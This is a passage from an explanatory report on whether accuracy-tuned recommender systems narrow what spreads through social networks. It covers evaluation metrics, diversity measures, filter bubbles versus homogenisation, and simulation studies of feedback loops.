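# Do accuracy-tuned recommender systems narrow what spreads through social networks, and what does it cost to widen it?

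## How recommenders and social networks decide what people see

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. The items may be films, songs, restaurants, news stories, posts or other people's accounts. Shops and streaming services use recommenders because nobody can look through a catalogue of millions. Social networks have a similar problem, since the accounts a person follows can publish more in a day than that person will read. The items the software puts near the top of the screen are the most likely to be seen.

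Social networks differ from shops in that their users pass things to one another. A post that a recommender shows to one person may therefore reach thousands through that person.

### Learning from past choices

A recommender starts from a record of who chose what. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis on how researchers test these systems, divides the record into explicit feedback, such as likes and star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases, from which the software infers preferences that users never stated. The record is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Almost all the cells are blank, and the recommender has to guess what belongs in them. For the experiments in *A Neural Influence Diffusion Model for Social Recommendation* (2019), Wu, Sun and colleagues prepared data from the review site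 Yelp in which 17,237 users had given 204,448 ratings to 38,342 businesses, filling about 0.03% of the cells.

The usual way to guess what someone will like is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. If Ana and Ben liked the same six restaurants, and Ben also liked a seventh, the system suggests the seventh to Ana without needing any information about the food.

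Most modern versions do this less directly, by giving every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. They predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a restaurant with the vector (0.8, 0.3) get a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. The same user and a restaurant with the vector (0.1, 0.9) get 0.18. The numbers begin as small random values, and training adjusts them until the items people chose tend to score above those they did not. For each chosen item, Wu and colleagues drew ten unchosen ones at random to stand in for dislikes. Some of those ten will be places the user has never heard of, so the model learns to score some places lower only because they were unfamiliar to the user.

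### Testing on hidden choices

A recommender's accuracy is how well it predicts the items a user goes on to choose. Live tests are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use old data. They hide part of each user's record, train the system on the rest, and check whether the hidden choices rank near the top of its list. *Neural Hybrid Recommender* (2019), for instance, hid each user's most recent choice.

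Two scores recur throughout this literature, the hit ratio (HR) and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Suppose that Ana's hidden choice is a noodle bar, and that the recommender offers her this list of five:

1. a pizzeria
2. a burger restaurant
3. the noodle bar
4. a café
5. a bakery

HR@5, the hit ratio for a list of five, is 1 because the hidden choice is on the list. Otherwise it would be 0. NDCG@5 also depends on the choice's position. For a single hidden choice at position *i*, *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) gives the formula as log 2 / log(*i* + 1). The noodle bar is third, so its score is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. It would have scored 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.39 in fifth, and 0 if it had missed the list. When a user has several hidden choices, HR reflects how many of them are on the list, while NDCG adds up the scores for their positions and divides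 by the total for a perfect ordering. Researchers then average over users.

DiffNet, the model that Wu and colleagues proposed, reached an HR@10 of 0.3477 and an NDCG@10 of 0.2121 on the Yelp data. It placed roughly a third of the hidden likes in the top ten, picking them out from among 1,000 randomly drawn businesses that the user had not rated. A random ordering would have placed only about 1% of the hidden likes there. The tests in *Neural Hybrid Recommender* used 100 random items per user, where chance alone gives about 10%. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and it is safer to compare systems within one experiment.

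HR is the same for a hit in first place and a hit in fifth. Neither of these scores depends on what else is on the list. Ana's list would still have scored 1 and 0.5 if the other four entries had all been noodle bars on the same street, so variety has to be measured separately.

Ana may never have come across the bakery in fifth place, and she might love it. The test has no record of her going there, so it counts the bakery as a wrong answer. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, call this the missing-as-negative assumption, and point out that it penalises good suggestions of obscure items and favours systems that concentrate on popular ones. The blanks in the table are not a random sample of dislikes, because existing recommenders show popular items more often and users mostly select things they expect to like (*KuaiRec*,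 2022). In simulations, Tian (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, found cases where the standard test ranked a plain list of popular items above a perfect personalised recommender.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how much this matters outside a simulation, using two public datasets that now include a small but much fuller record of what some users think. For the film site MovieLens, 51 users had said how interested they were in films that several recommenders suggested to them. For the Chinese video app Kuaishou, 1,411 users had viewed nearly all of 3,327 short videos. Parajuli and colleagues ranked 45 recommendation models, in about a hundred configurations, first with the ordinary hidden-choice test and then with the fuller record. They compared the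 two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

On MovieLens, τ never rose above 0.29 when the aim was to put very interesting films in a list of ten. The model that did best on the fuller record came 40th under the hidden-choice test that agreed most closely with that record. On the Kuaishou data, every version of the test gave a negative τ, from −0.17 down to −0.59, so models that scored better on the test tended to do worse on the fuller record. I would not treat the Kuaishou result as typical, because the data lack a usable time order and the experiment treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have handicapped some of the models. Still, the agreement on MovieLens is weak enough to make small differences in HR or NDCG hard to interpret.

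This matters for judging whether widening what people see makes recommendations worse. A recommender that reaches beyond a user's habits will more often suggest things the user has never met, which a hidden-choice test counts as wrong by default. A fall in HR could mean that users are getting worse recommendations or that good ones are being counted as wrong, and we can't tell which from HR alone.

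### The social graph

The social graph consists of users (its nodes) and the follows or friendships between them (its edges). A follow runs from follower to followed, while a friendship runs both ways. Researchers store the graph as a square table, the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two users are connected and a 0 elsewhere. This report later uses the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, λ1, to measure how easily things spread. Real graphs are sparse. The Yelp users above had 143,765 links among them, or about eight each.

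The social graph helps predict what people will like because friends tend to have similar tastes. DiffNet blends each user's vector with those of the people that user trusts or follows, then repeats the step to include friends of friends. Part of its accuracy comes from treating people as similar to those they know, since removing the blending lowered its HR@10 on Yelp from 0.3477 to 0.3145.

A recommender acts on a social network in two ways. The more familiar one is picking posts for the feed, the stream of items a user scrolls through. Meta describes how Facebook does this. The software first gathers recent posts from the user's friends and from the Pages and Groups the user has followed or joined. More than 100 models then use thousands of signals to predict, for example, whether the user will click on, comment on, share or spend time looking at each post. The system combines these predictions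 into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustment so that one source does not fill the screen. Finally, it adds advertisements and recommended posts from accounts the user has no connection to. The For You feed on X works similarly. According to code published by X (2026), it takes posts from followed accounts and posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, and ranks them all with a single model.

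The other way is to suggest accounts to follow. When a user accepts a suggestion, the graph gains an edge, and everything the followed account later posts or shares becomes a candidate for that user's feed. One good or bad suggestion can therefore affect what the user sees for years, whereas picking a post changes what they see that day but not the graph. But getting people to accept a suggestion is harder than getting them to glance at a post.

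Resharing links recommenders and social networks. When a user reshares a post, it becomes a candidate for each follower's feed. The feeds rank it, and some of the followers who see it reshare it in turn. As an invented example, suppose a post first reaches 100 people, 2 of them reshare it, and each reshare brings it to 50 new readers. The second round also reaches 100 people, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers. If only 1 person in 100 reshares it, the rounds shrink to 50, then 25, and the post stops spreading after reaching about 200 people. If 3 in 100 do, the rounds grow to 150, then 225. A modest change in ranking can therefore have a large effect on reach. Ranking influences who sees the post at the start and how many followers see each reshare, and account suggestions influence how many followers there are.

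### Ranked and chronological feeds

A ranked feed orders posts by the user's predicted response to them. The main alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Many platforms offer both. Facebook, for example, keeps a chronological version in its Feeds tab.

A chronological feed has biases of its own, so it isn't a neutral baseline for judging a ranked one. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times the space of one that posts once. On X and Facebook, the ranked feed also brings in strangers' posts, so switching between the feeds changes the pool of posts as well as their order. Comparing the two feeds therefore measures the combined effect of both changes rather than the effect of ranking alone.

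A ranked feed can predict very well which posts users will reply to and still show them posts they would rather see less of, because people reply to things that annoy them. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

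### The filter bubble and two questions

The clash that Epstein and colleagues found runs against the best-known complaint about personalisation, which is that it shows people too much of what suits them. The internet activist Eli Pariser named this complaint in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He worried that software trained on people's past clicks would surround them with the familiar, and that they wouldn't notice what was missing. In one example, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One got prominent links about the uprising on the first page of results, and the other got none. This was an anecdote about search engines, and when the journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar that year with five people of differing politics, the results barely varied. But the idea was easy to apply to social networks, where a bubble can form among connected users.

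Wu and Chockchowwat (2021) argue in *Step Out of Your Comfort Zone* that recommenders become more accurate by using information about a user's community, so they tend to suggest people and posts from inside it. Users respond to these suggestions, the system trains on their responses, and over time the network may split into groups with little information passing between them. Wu and Chockchowwat propose training the recommender to help information spread as well as to predict users' choices.

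That argument raises two empirical questions. The first is whether, and by how much, training for accuracy narrows what travels through a social network. The second is how much accuracy a platform loses if it also trains for spread. Improving spread would not necessarily fix the filter bubble, because a network could carry posts to far more people while everyone in it sees the same few kinds of post.

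## What it means for information to narrow

People who say that information is narrowing may mean a fall in any of four things. Individual diversity is the variety of items one person sees or consumes. Aggregate diversity is the variety across the whole population. Cross-group exposure is the share of what people see that comes from outside their own community or political side. Spreading capacity is how easily an item passed from user to user takes hold in a network, whatever its content. Any of these can rise while another falls, and some of the disagreement about filter bubbles comes from researchers measuring different ones.

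### Entropy and the Gini coefficient

Researchers usually measure variety by sorting items into topics and computing the Shannon entropy of the mix. If a fraction pₖ of what a person sees is about topic k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where the sum runs over all the topics, and a topic the person never sees adds nothing. A person who sees only one topic scores 0. An even split between two topics gives ln 2, or 0.69, and an even split among four gives ln 4, or 1.39. A 90/10 split between two topics gives only 0.33, because the second topic hardly features.

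Individual diversity is the average of these scores over all users. For aggregate diversity, researchers combine all users' mixes into one and apply the formula to that.

An average can hide large differences between users. The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, shows how unequally diversity is spread among them. For U users with entropies s₁ to s_U and mean s̄, it is

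G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2U² s̄)

G is 0 when every user has the same entropy, and it approaches 1 when only one user in a large population sees any variety. If two of four users see one topic each and the other two each see an even mix of two topics, the entropies are 0, 0, 0.69 and 0.69, and G is 0.5.

Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, computed both scores for 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of the US Congress, with the tweets sorted into 21 topics. Average entropy rose from 0.84 in 2014 to 1.31 in 2017 and did not change in 2018. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.50 to 0.32 over the same three years, then rose to 0.36 in 2018, so users became more unequal even though the average stayed the same.

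Measured entropy also depends on how much a person retweets. Someone who retweets once scores 0, however broad their interests. Wang and Chang derive an approximation in which measured entropy falls short of its true value by about (K − 1)/2n, where K is the number of topics and n is the number of retweets. Their users averaged 13 retweets in 2014 and 43 in 2018. By this formula, that increase alone would raise measured entropy by about 0.54, and the observed rise was 0.47. The approximation is rough for such small counts, and it overstates the effect for people who stick to a few topics. Even so, much of the apparent broadening could reflect people retweeting more.

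Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, which used a year of data from Kuaishou. For some comparisons, they divided each user's entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories that user had watched. However, this correction gives a person who watches two categories equally the same perfect score as one who watches twenty equally.

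*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) applies the Gini coefficient to products instead of people. A high value means a few products take most of the sales, so a rising coefficient means falling aggregate diversity. It does not measure inequality between users.

### Four people and four topics

In a hypothetical network of four people, Ana sees only posts about football, Ben only tennis, Cara only elections and Dan only taxes. The entropy of each person's topic mix is 0, while the pooled mix contains all four topics equally and has an entropy of ln 4. A recommender then starts showing everyone an even mix of football and tennis.

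| What the four people see | Average individual entropy | Aggregate entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees only their own topic | 0 | ln 4 (1.39) |
| All see football and tennis equally | ln 2 (0.69) | ln 2 (0.69) |
| All see all four topics equally | ln 4 (1.39) | ln 4 (1.39) |

Individual diversity has risen from 0 to ln 2, while aggregate diversity has fallen from ln 4 to ln 2. All four people's feeds have become more varied, but elections and taxes have disappeared from the network. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) uses the same shift to explain how a recommender can broaden each person's choices while concentrating the group's choices on fewer items. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had already argued that recommenders can push each shopper towards new products and still push them all towards the same ones.

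Neither entropy score depends on who wrote the posts. Suppose Ana and Ben are in one community, Cara and Dan are in another, and everyone still sees an even mix of football and tennis. If Ana's community writes all the football posts and Cara's writes all the tennis posts, half of what each person sees comes from the other community. If each community instead reads only its own posts on both sports, cross-group exposure is zero, but the topic entropies are the same.

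*Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) uses a measure called community openness, which is closely related to cross-group exposure. It is the number of links that cross a community's boundary minus the number inside the community, divided by the total. The score is −1 when all the links stay inside, 0 when half do and 1 when none do. The links join news readers to the articles they clicked, and an algorithm finds the communities from those clicks. People in different communities therefore have different reading habits, but not necessarily different politics.

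Spreading capacity differs from all of these. Suppose the four people follow one another and reshare everything, so any message reaches the whole network, but only Dan ever posts. Messages spread as easily as possible, but if we sort them by source instead of topic, individual and aggregate entropy are both 0. The largest eigenvalue λ1, a proxy for spreading capacity, would be the same if all four people posted, because it depends only on who is connected to whom.

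### Growing apart and growing alike

When the four people move from separate topics to the same two, they become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. In a filter bubble, people become less alike. People use "narrowing" for both, but reducing one may make the other worse.

Aggregate diversity can fall because individuals see less variety or because what they see becomes more alike. The total alone can't distinguish these causes, but entropy can be split to separate them. If every user counts equally, aggregate entropy is the average individual entropy plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much users' mixes differ. The divergence is ln 4 when each of the four people sees a single, different topic, and 0 when they all see the same mix of two topics.

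Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, make a similar split for items that lie along a line according to genre. Their inter-user diversity is the variance, across users, of each user's average genre. Their intra-user diversity is the variance of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over users. They define the two effects as follows:

- filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity
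- homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Suppose four users have average genres of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and each divides their time equally between items one unit to the left and one unit to the right of their average. Inter-user diversity is 5 and intra-user diversity is 1, so the filter bubble effect is 5. If a recommender pulls every average halfway towards zero, the effect drops to 1.25 and homogeneity rises from 0.20 to 0.62, even though no user's own range has widened.

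Anwar and colleagues found something similar when they simulated 1,000 users who each chose one item per round for 100 rounds. Compared with no recommendations, recommenders that relied on past consumption weakened the filter bubble effect by drawing people towards the most common genres, and they hardly changed intra-user diversity. A recommender designed to promote niche items increased both kinds of diversity. By the ratio above, it strengthened the filter bubble effect even though the average user consumed a wider range of genres. It seems odd to call that a worse bubble, and the ratio is hard to interpret without its two components.

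Holtz and colleagues report that personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify increased what they call "aggregate diversity", but their score measures how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix. In the network of four, the score would be 0.25 if each person saw only their own topic, and 0 if everyone saw the same mix, whether that was football and tennis or all four topics. The Spotify result is therefore evidence that listeners' mixes became less alike, but it doesn't show whether listeners as a group heard a wider range of podcasts.

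### Narrower than what?

Every claim of narrowing needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the claim is true. Suppose Ana's ranked feed is an even mix of football and tennis. It is narrower than a chronological feed if the accounts she follows post equally about all four topics, but wider than her own choices if she would have picked only football.

A chronological feed is the natural comparison for a social network, but its variety depends on whom people follow. Kang and Lerman (2015), in *User Effort and Network Structure Mediate Access to Information in Networks*, studied Twitter data from 2011 to 2014, before the platform introduced its ranked timeline. Users whose contacts bridged otherwise separate parts of the network received more varied topics. So did users who posted more, even among those in similar network positions, but having more contacts did not in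 itself help. Ranking may therefore narrow the feed of an active user whose contacts span separate groups and widen that of someone whose contacts all know one another.

The amount of ranking matters as well. Wang and Chang simulated feeds that combined posts spreading through follows with posts chosen by an algorithm, and scored their entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Average entropy was 0.57 with no algorithm, 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12% of what users saw, 0.57 at about 35%, and 0.36 when it supplied everything. Compared with follows alone, the same algorithm could widen or narrow what people shared, depending on how much of the feed it supplied.

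A popularity list is a different sort of baseline because it is uniform by design. In the Spotify experiment, the comparison group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their own age group, gender and country. Personalising the list made listeners less alike, which is unsurprising because the alternative gave everyone in a group the same ten podcasts. Lee and Hosanagar instead compared recommendations at an online retailer with no recommendations, and found that recommendations made sales more concentrated. The two experiments also differed in products, algorithms and measures, so the baseline can explain only part of the contrast.

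Researchers compare a feed with the user's own choices to try to separate the software's influence from the person's taste. Li and colleagues found that Kuaishou users watched a less varied set of videos than the recommender showed them, which suggests that users narrow things further themselves. But the videos people watch are a subset of those they are shown, so they can never cover more categories, and the recommender chose what to show. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) describes earlier research in which even users who did not follow recommendations behaved as if they were in a filter bubble, which is some evidence that people narrow their consumption without a recommender's help.

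In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed users' behavior while keeping the recommender fixed. They had a language model play 200 users over eight rounds, first with instructions to seek out unfamiliar items and then with instructions to rely on the recommendations. In one comparison using film data, making the users more adventurous slowed the decline in diversity more than switching to another recommender did. Simulated users may follow instructions more readily than real people change their habits, but the result is a good reason not to blame a fall in diversity on the algorithm alone.

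The hardest baseline to observe is what people would see with no platform at all. A shop that removes its recommendations still has a search box and a front page, and the simulated users in Anwar and colleagues' study could still choose from every item without recommendations. Someone who left a social network might read a newspaper, talk to colleagues or watch more television. If they would never have bought the newspaper, a feed narrower than the newspaper could still add to the variety of what they see in a week.

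### Broad topics and fine ones

Entropy and the other diversity scores also depend on how finely researchers sort items. Suppose a recommender moves Ana from an even mix of football and elections to an even mix of football, tennis, rugby and athletics. If each topic has its own label, her entropy doubles from ln 2 to ln 4, so her feed counts as wider. If the only labels are "sport" and "politics", her entropy falls from ln 2 to 0, and the same change counts as narrowing.

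Whether the information people see appears to narrow can depend on how it is categorised. Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, followed 400,000 new users of a Chinese short-video app for a year and calculated what share of the available categories each user saw each week, using three ways of sorting the same videos. With 58 broad categories, users' coverage clearly declined towards the end of the year. With 326 narrower categories they found no narrowing, and with 512 they found very little.

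Coverage was lower at the finer levels throughout. Users typically saw under a tenth of the categories there, compared with about a fifth at the broadest level. This may be why Feng and colleagues summarise the study as finding a stronger filter bubble in finer categories. That summary fits the level of coverage, but coverage fell most clearly over time in the broad categories.

The choice of categories can reverse a comparison between two recommenders. Wang and colleagues ran seven news recommenders repeatedly on data from Microsoft News. Among the top 20 stories, a system called Hi-Fi Ark covered fewer broad categories than one called NRMS (an average of 4.6 versus 5.1) but more subcategories (10.4 versus 9.8). The comparison also depends on the length of the list. In the top 100 stories, all seven systems covered about 13 broad categories.

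## The argument that accuracy narrows exposure, and its weak points

Nothing in a recommender's training goal asks for a narrow feed. Wu and Chockchowwat's claim that accuracy tends to produce one anyway depends on a chain of premises:

1. An accurate model favours items that resemble what the user chose before.
2. Users choose mostly from what the system puts in front of them.
3. The system trains on those choices, so its next recommendations resemble them even more closely.
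4. Friends' choices also feed the predictions, which makes recommendations specific to a community.
5. Users reshare what they see, so a change to one person's feed carries over to the feeds of that person's followers.

Each premise is at least partly true, but not all of them support the conclusion that feeds narrow. Whether feeds narrow depends a good deal on user behavior, which researchers have mostly assumed rather than measured.

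### Past choices and popular items

Recommendations resemble past choices because training moves a user's vector towards the vectors of items the user chose. The hidden-choice test then rewards the system for finding more items nearby.

Tuning for accuracy can also drop a person's lesser interests from her recommendations. Suppose Ana's next click will be on one of twenty stories. Ten are about football, with a 6% chance each, and ten are about opera, with a 4% chance each. A list of the ten football stories has a 60% chance of containing her next click, while a list with five of each has a 50% chance. The more accurate list has no opera on it, although opera accounts for 40% of her clicks.

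A feed can also be narrow because the user's interests are narrow. If Ben clicks only on tennis, an accurate system will show him tennis. Feng and colleagues point out that the usual diversity scores do not distinguish this from narrowing caused by the system. Accuracy can therefore appear to cause narrowness that comes from users' own tastes.

Popularity is a bigger problem for the premise, because many recommenders favour items that a lot of people have chosen, which may have little to do with Ana's own record. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase records to simulate shoppers. Repeated rounds of recommendation and retraining led to homogenisation, which is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble. Each shopper's purchases became more varied, while the group's became less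 varied and concentrated on a few popular items.

### What readers do with more control

People may also narrow their own reading, in which case the recommender reflects their choices more than it shapes them. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested what readers do when they can influence their recommendations. In late 2021, 102 American voters each used a political news recommender for about an hour, until they had voted 30 articles up or down. The articles came from 41 outlets, which the rating site AllSides had scored from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). The system started from a questionnaire about each reader's views and retrained after every vote.

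Half the readers could only vote. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about them and use sliders to change the political leaning and amount of coverage for each of 11 topics.

Liu and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the political ratings among the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Diversity fell by 0.16 for readers who could only vote and by 0.17 for readers with sliders. The sliders had more effect on how extreme the articles were than on diversity. The articles' average distance from the political centre fell by 0.20 with sliders and by 0.08 without. Among readers with sliders, feeds that started out moderately or very extreme moved about 0.4 closer to the centre. Feeds that started nearest the centre moved 0.15 away from it, but this change was small enough to be chance.

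Giving readers control therefore made the average feed more moderate without making it more varied. The sliders only set averages, so readers had no way to ask for variety, and the result does not show that they did not want it. A reader who wanted both liberal and conservative articles about abortion could only ask for the middle, and the system could meet that request with centrist articles alone. Readers were also poor judges of what they had seen. Those without sliders tended to agree that their articles had been politically diverse, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of them.

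Thirty votes were enough to narrow the feeds of both groups, which fits the argument that accuracy narrows exposure. But every reader's votes retrained the system, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from retraining and how much from readers' tastes.

### A feedback loop, step by step

A simulation can separate the two, because the researcher decides what the users' tastes are. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users as follows:

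1. Each user receives a fixed set of tastes and each item a fixed set of attributes. The match between them determines how much the user would value the item, from 0 to 1. Users can perceive about 98% of that value before they choose.
2. For the first ten rounds, users see only new items in random order. Ten new items arrive in every round.
3. The system trains on everything users have chosen so far and ranks the existing items for each user. It then mixes in some new ones.
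4. Each user chooses exactly one item that they have not chosen before. They take the item with the highest score, which is its perceived value multiplied by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is its position in the list.
5. The system retrains on the new choices, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for 90 rounds.

The multiplier in step 4 is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth, so a user will pick the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to them.

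Chaney and colleagues tested several recommenders, along with a random ranking and an "ideal" one that used each user's true values. They paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and measured the overlap in their choices with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number either chose. If two people choose ten items each and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the overlap under the ideal ranking.

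When a system was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. Overlap kept growing when the system was retrained every round, but users did not get correspondingly better items. Users whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's also tended to get the least value. Overlap also rose between randomly paired users, most when the system ranked items by popularity.

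This supports the premise about retraining, but the users became more alike instead of separating into bubbles. Overlap between users also differs from the diversity of each user's choices, since Ana and Ben could choose the same hundred items and each still cover a hundred topics.

The result depends on users giving weight to position. If they ignored it, they would choose whatever they valued most, and the ranking would not matter. Chaney and colleagues say that their results held for other versions of the position effect, so the exact formula does not seem crucial. The simulated users also have to choose something from the list every round, whereas a real person who dislikes everything on it can search for something else or close the app.

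### When tastes change

The users in that simulation never change their minds, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies users who do. In its main simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Broadly, clicking on an item strengthens the user's interest in it, and not clicking weakens it.

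A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, and a random recommender was the slowest. All but the random one soon settled on showing the same five items repeatedly. This is the most direct support for the idea that accuracy itself causes narrowing, but the two learning systems also tried unfamiliar items on purpose, so accuracy was not the only difference.

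The assumption about clicks largely determines the outcome, as a simpler version of the model shows. In this version, a user's interest μ in an item changes each time the item appears:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 117 after 50 appearances. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, an interest of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and settles at 2 however often the item appears. A positive k describes someone who gets hooked. A k just below zero describes someone whose enthusiasm wears off, so no recommender can push their interest to an extreme. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers typically don't know which kind of dynamics real users follow, and the same person could easily get hooked on one topic and tired of another.

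Social networks also have a constant supply of new posts. When Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues added new items at a steady rate, the random and learning recommenders stopped driving interests to extremes, but the one with exact knowledge still did.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm to simulate users, and varied how often those users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often tended to consume more varied items, in line with the group's 2025 result. But individual diversity fell over time in every case, whichever recommender they used.

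These findings are compatible. In an invented example, entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.6 for users who rarely follow recommendations and from 2.4 to 2.0 for users who often do. The second group ends up with more variety than the first, but less than it started with.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. But they also report that following recommendations more often mainly changed the level of diversity, not its path over time. If diversity falls about as fast for people who mostly choose for themselves, the recommender is probably not the main cause of the decline. The rule for independent choices might produce one on its own, because it draws 40% of a user's options from items that are popular overall, 40% from the user's past favourites and only 20% from items the user has never tried.

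Most of these simulations use conventional recommenders. Newer generative systems represent each item as a series of codes and recommend items by generating codes. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), which used language models to simulate users, found another type of narrowing in these systems, in which recommendations concentrate on fewer codes. Measuring diversity by the usual topic categories could miss this.

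### Friends' tastes

Adding data from friends makes recommendations more specific to a community only if friends like similar things. In *Challenging Low Homophily in Social Recommendation*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the Jaccard index to measure how much connected users' preferences overlap on LastFM, the Chinese review site Douban, and Yelp. The average was about 0.1 or less, and for most pairs the overlap was close to zero.

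Friends may still have more in common than this suggests, because when people choose from a huge catalogue, overlap can be low even if their tastes are similar. The Yelp users described earlier averaged about 12 ratings each, among 38,342 businesses. If two users each rated 12 businesses and had two in common, their overlap would be only 2/22, or 0.09. Two people who each picked 12 businesses at random would almost never have one in common. The low averages are good evidence that a friend's record is a poor substitute for one's own, but finding out whether friends are unusually alike would require comparing them with strangers.

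Jiang, Gao and colleagues also found that DiffNet, the model that blends friends' vectors, became more accurate on networks where friends were more alike. They used this finding to improve existing models by removing links between users with dissimilar vectors from the model's copy of the social graph and adding the same number of links between similar users. A system tuned for accuracy in this way no longer draws on the friends who might have broadened its recommendations. The real friendships remain, though, so those friends can still pass posts on.

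Social ties may also limit how much a recommender can change what a population consumes. *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties* (Bressan, Leucci and colleagues, 2016) models people who make 80% of their purchases according to their own tastes and otherwise copy a past purchase of a randomly chosen contact. On six real social graphs, including graphs from Facebook and Twitter, a product's final market share stayed within 0.2% of what it would have been without copying.

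The effect was this small because no single person had much influence. Even the most influential users had only about as much influence as 80 average ones, in networks of tens of thousands of people or more. When Bressan and colleagues added a "media tycoon" who could reach everyone and always recommended the same product, that product's share rose by 5% to 50%, depending on the network and on people's initial tastes. A platform that promotes one post to all its users is more like the tycoon than a friend, so the small effect may not carry over to ranked feeds.

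Market share is also a poor guide to what individuals see. Suppose Ana would choose only football if left alone, Ben would choose only tennis, and each copies the other 20% of the time. In the long run, football makes up 83% of Ana's choices and 17% of Ben's. Its overall share is still 50%, so there is no distortion by this measure, even though each person now has a more varied mix and the two have become more alike.

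### A network that changes

The models so far either leave out the social network or keep it fixed, but a recommended post may lead someone to follow its author. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, let recommendations and the network change together. Their simulated users write posts, react to posts they see and sometimes follow the people who wrote them. Every five steps, the recommender retrains on the latest behaviour and connections.

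Users prefer to follow people like themselves. When a user comes across someone they have not interacted with, the chance of a follow is 73% if the two have identical interests and 27% if they have none in common.

Koley and Digrajkar ran the simulation for 50 steps with 100 users, switching on recommendations at step 10 or step 40. The early start produced a more tightly clustered network. Its transitivity, which measures how often two people who share a contact are also connected, was 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the late start. Content was 9% more diverse with the late start. Koley and Digrajkar think this is because users left to themselves form some links between groups, and these links survive once recommendations begin. If recommendations come first, users meet others like themselves before those links can form.

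However, users in the late-start runs had ten steps of recommendations and those in the early-start runs had forty, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of quantity. Koley and Digrajkar estimate that the number of recommendations directly accounts for 15% of the difference, but their users had not reached a stable state by step 50, and the late starters might have caught up. The gap in transitivity also shrank from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000. With 10,000 it was 5%, which was not statistically significant. Switching off the preference for similar people removed most of the clustering that recommendations had added, so the result depends heavily on that rule.

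In the simulation, the early start led to less diverse content than the late start, but posts travelled further, with an average spread score of 16.3 against 14.1. Recommendations also made the network denser and more clustered, and shortened the paths between users, compared with having no recommender.

### Mixing the algorithm with the network

Resharing can pass on the effects of a narrow feed, but it can also bring in posts that the algorithm would never have picked. Wang and Chang put both possibilities into one equation. Let **u** be the mix of topics that the algorithm infers a user wants, and **n** the mix that reaches the user through the accounts they follow. The user sees

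**h** = ρ**u** + (1 − ρ)**n**

where ρ is the algorithm's share of the feed, from 0 to 1.

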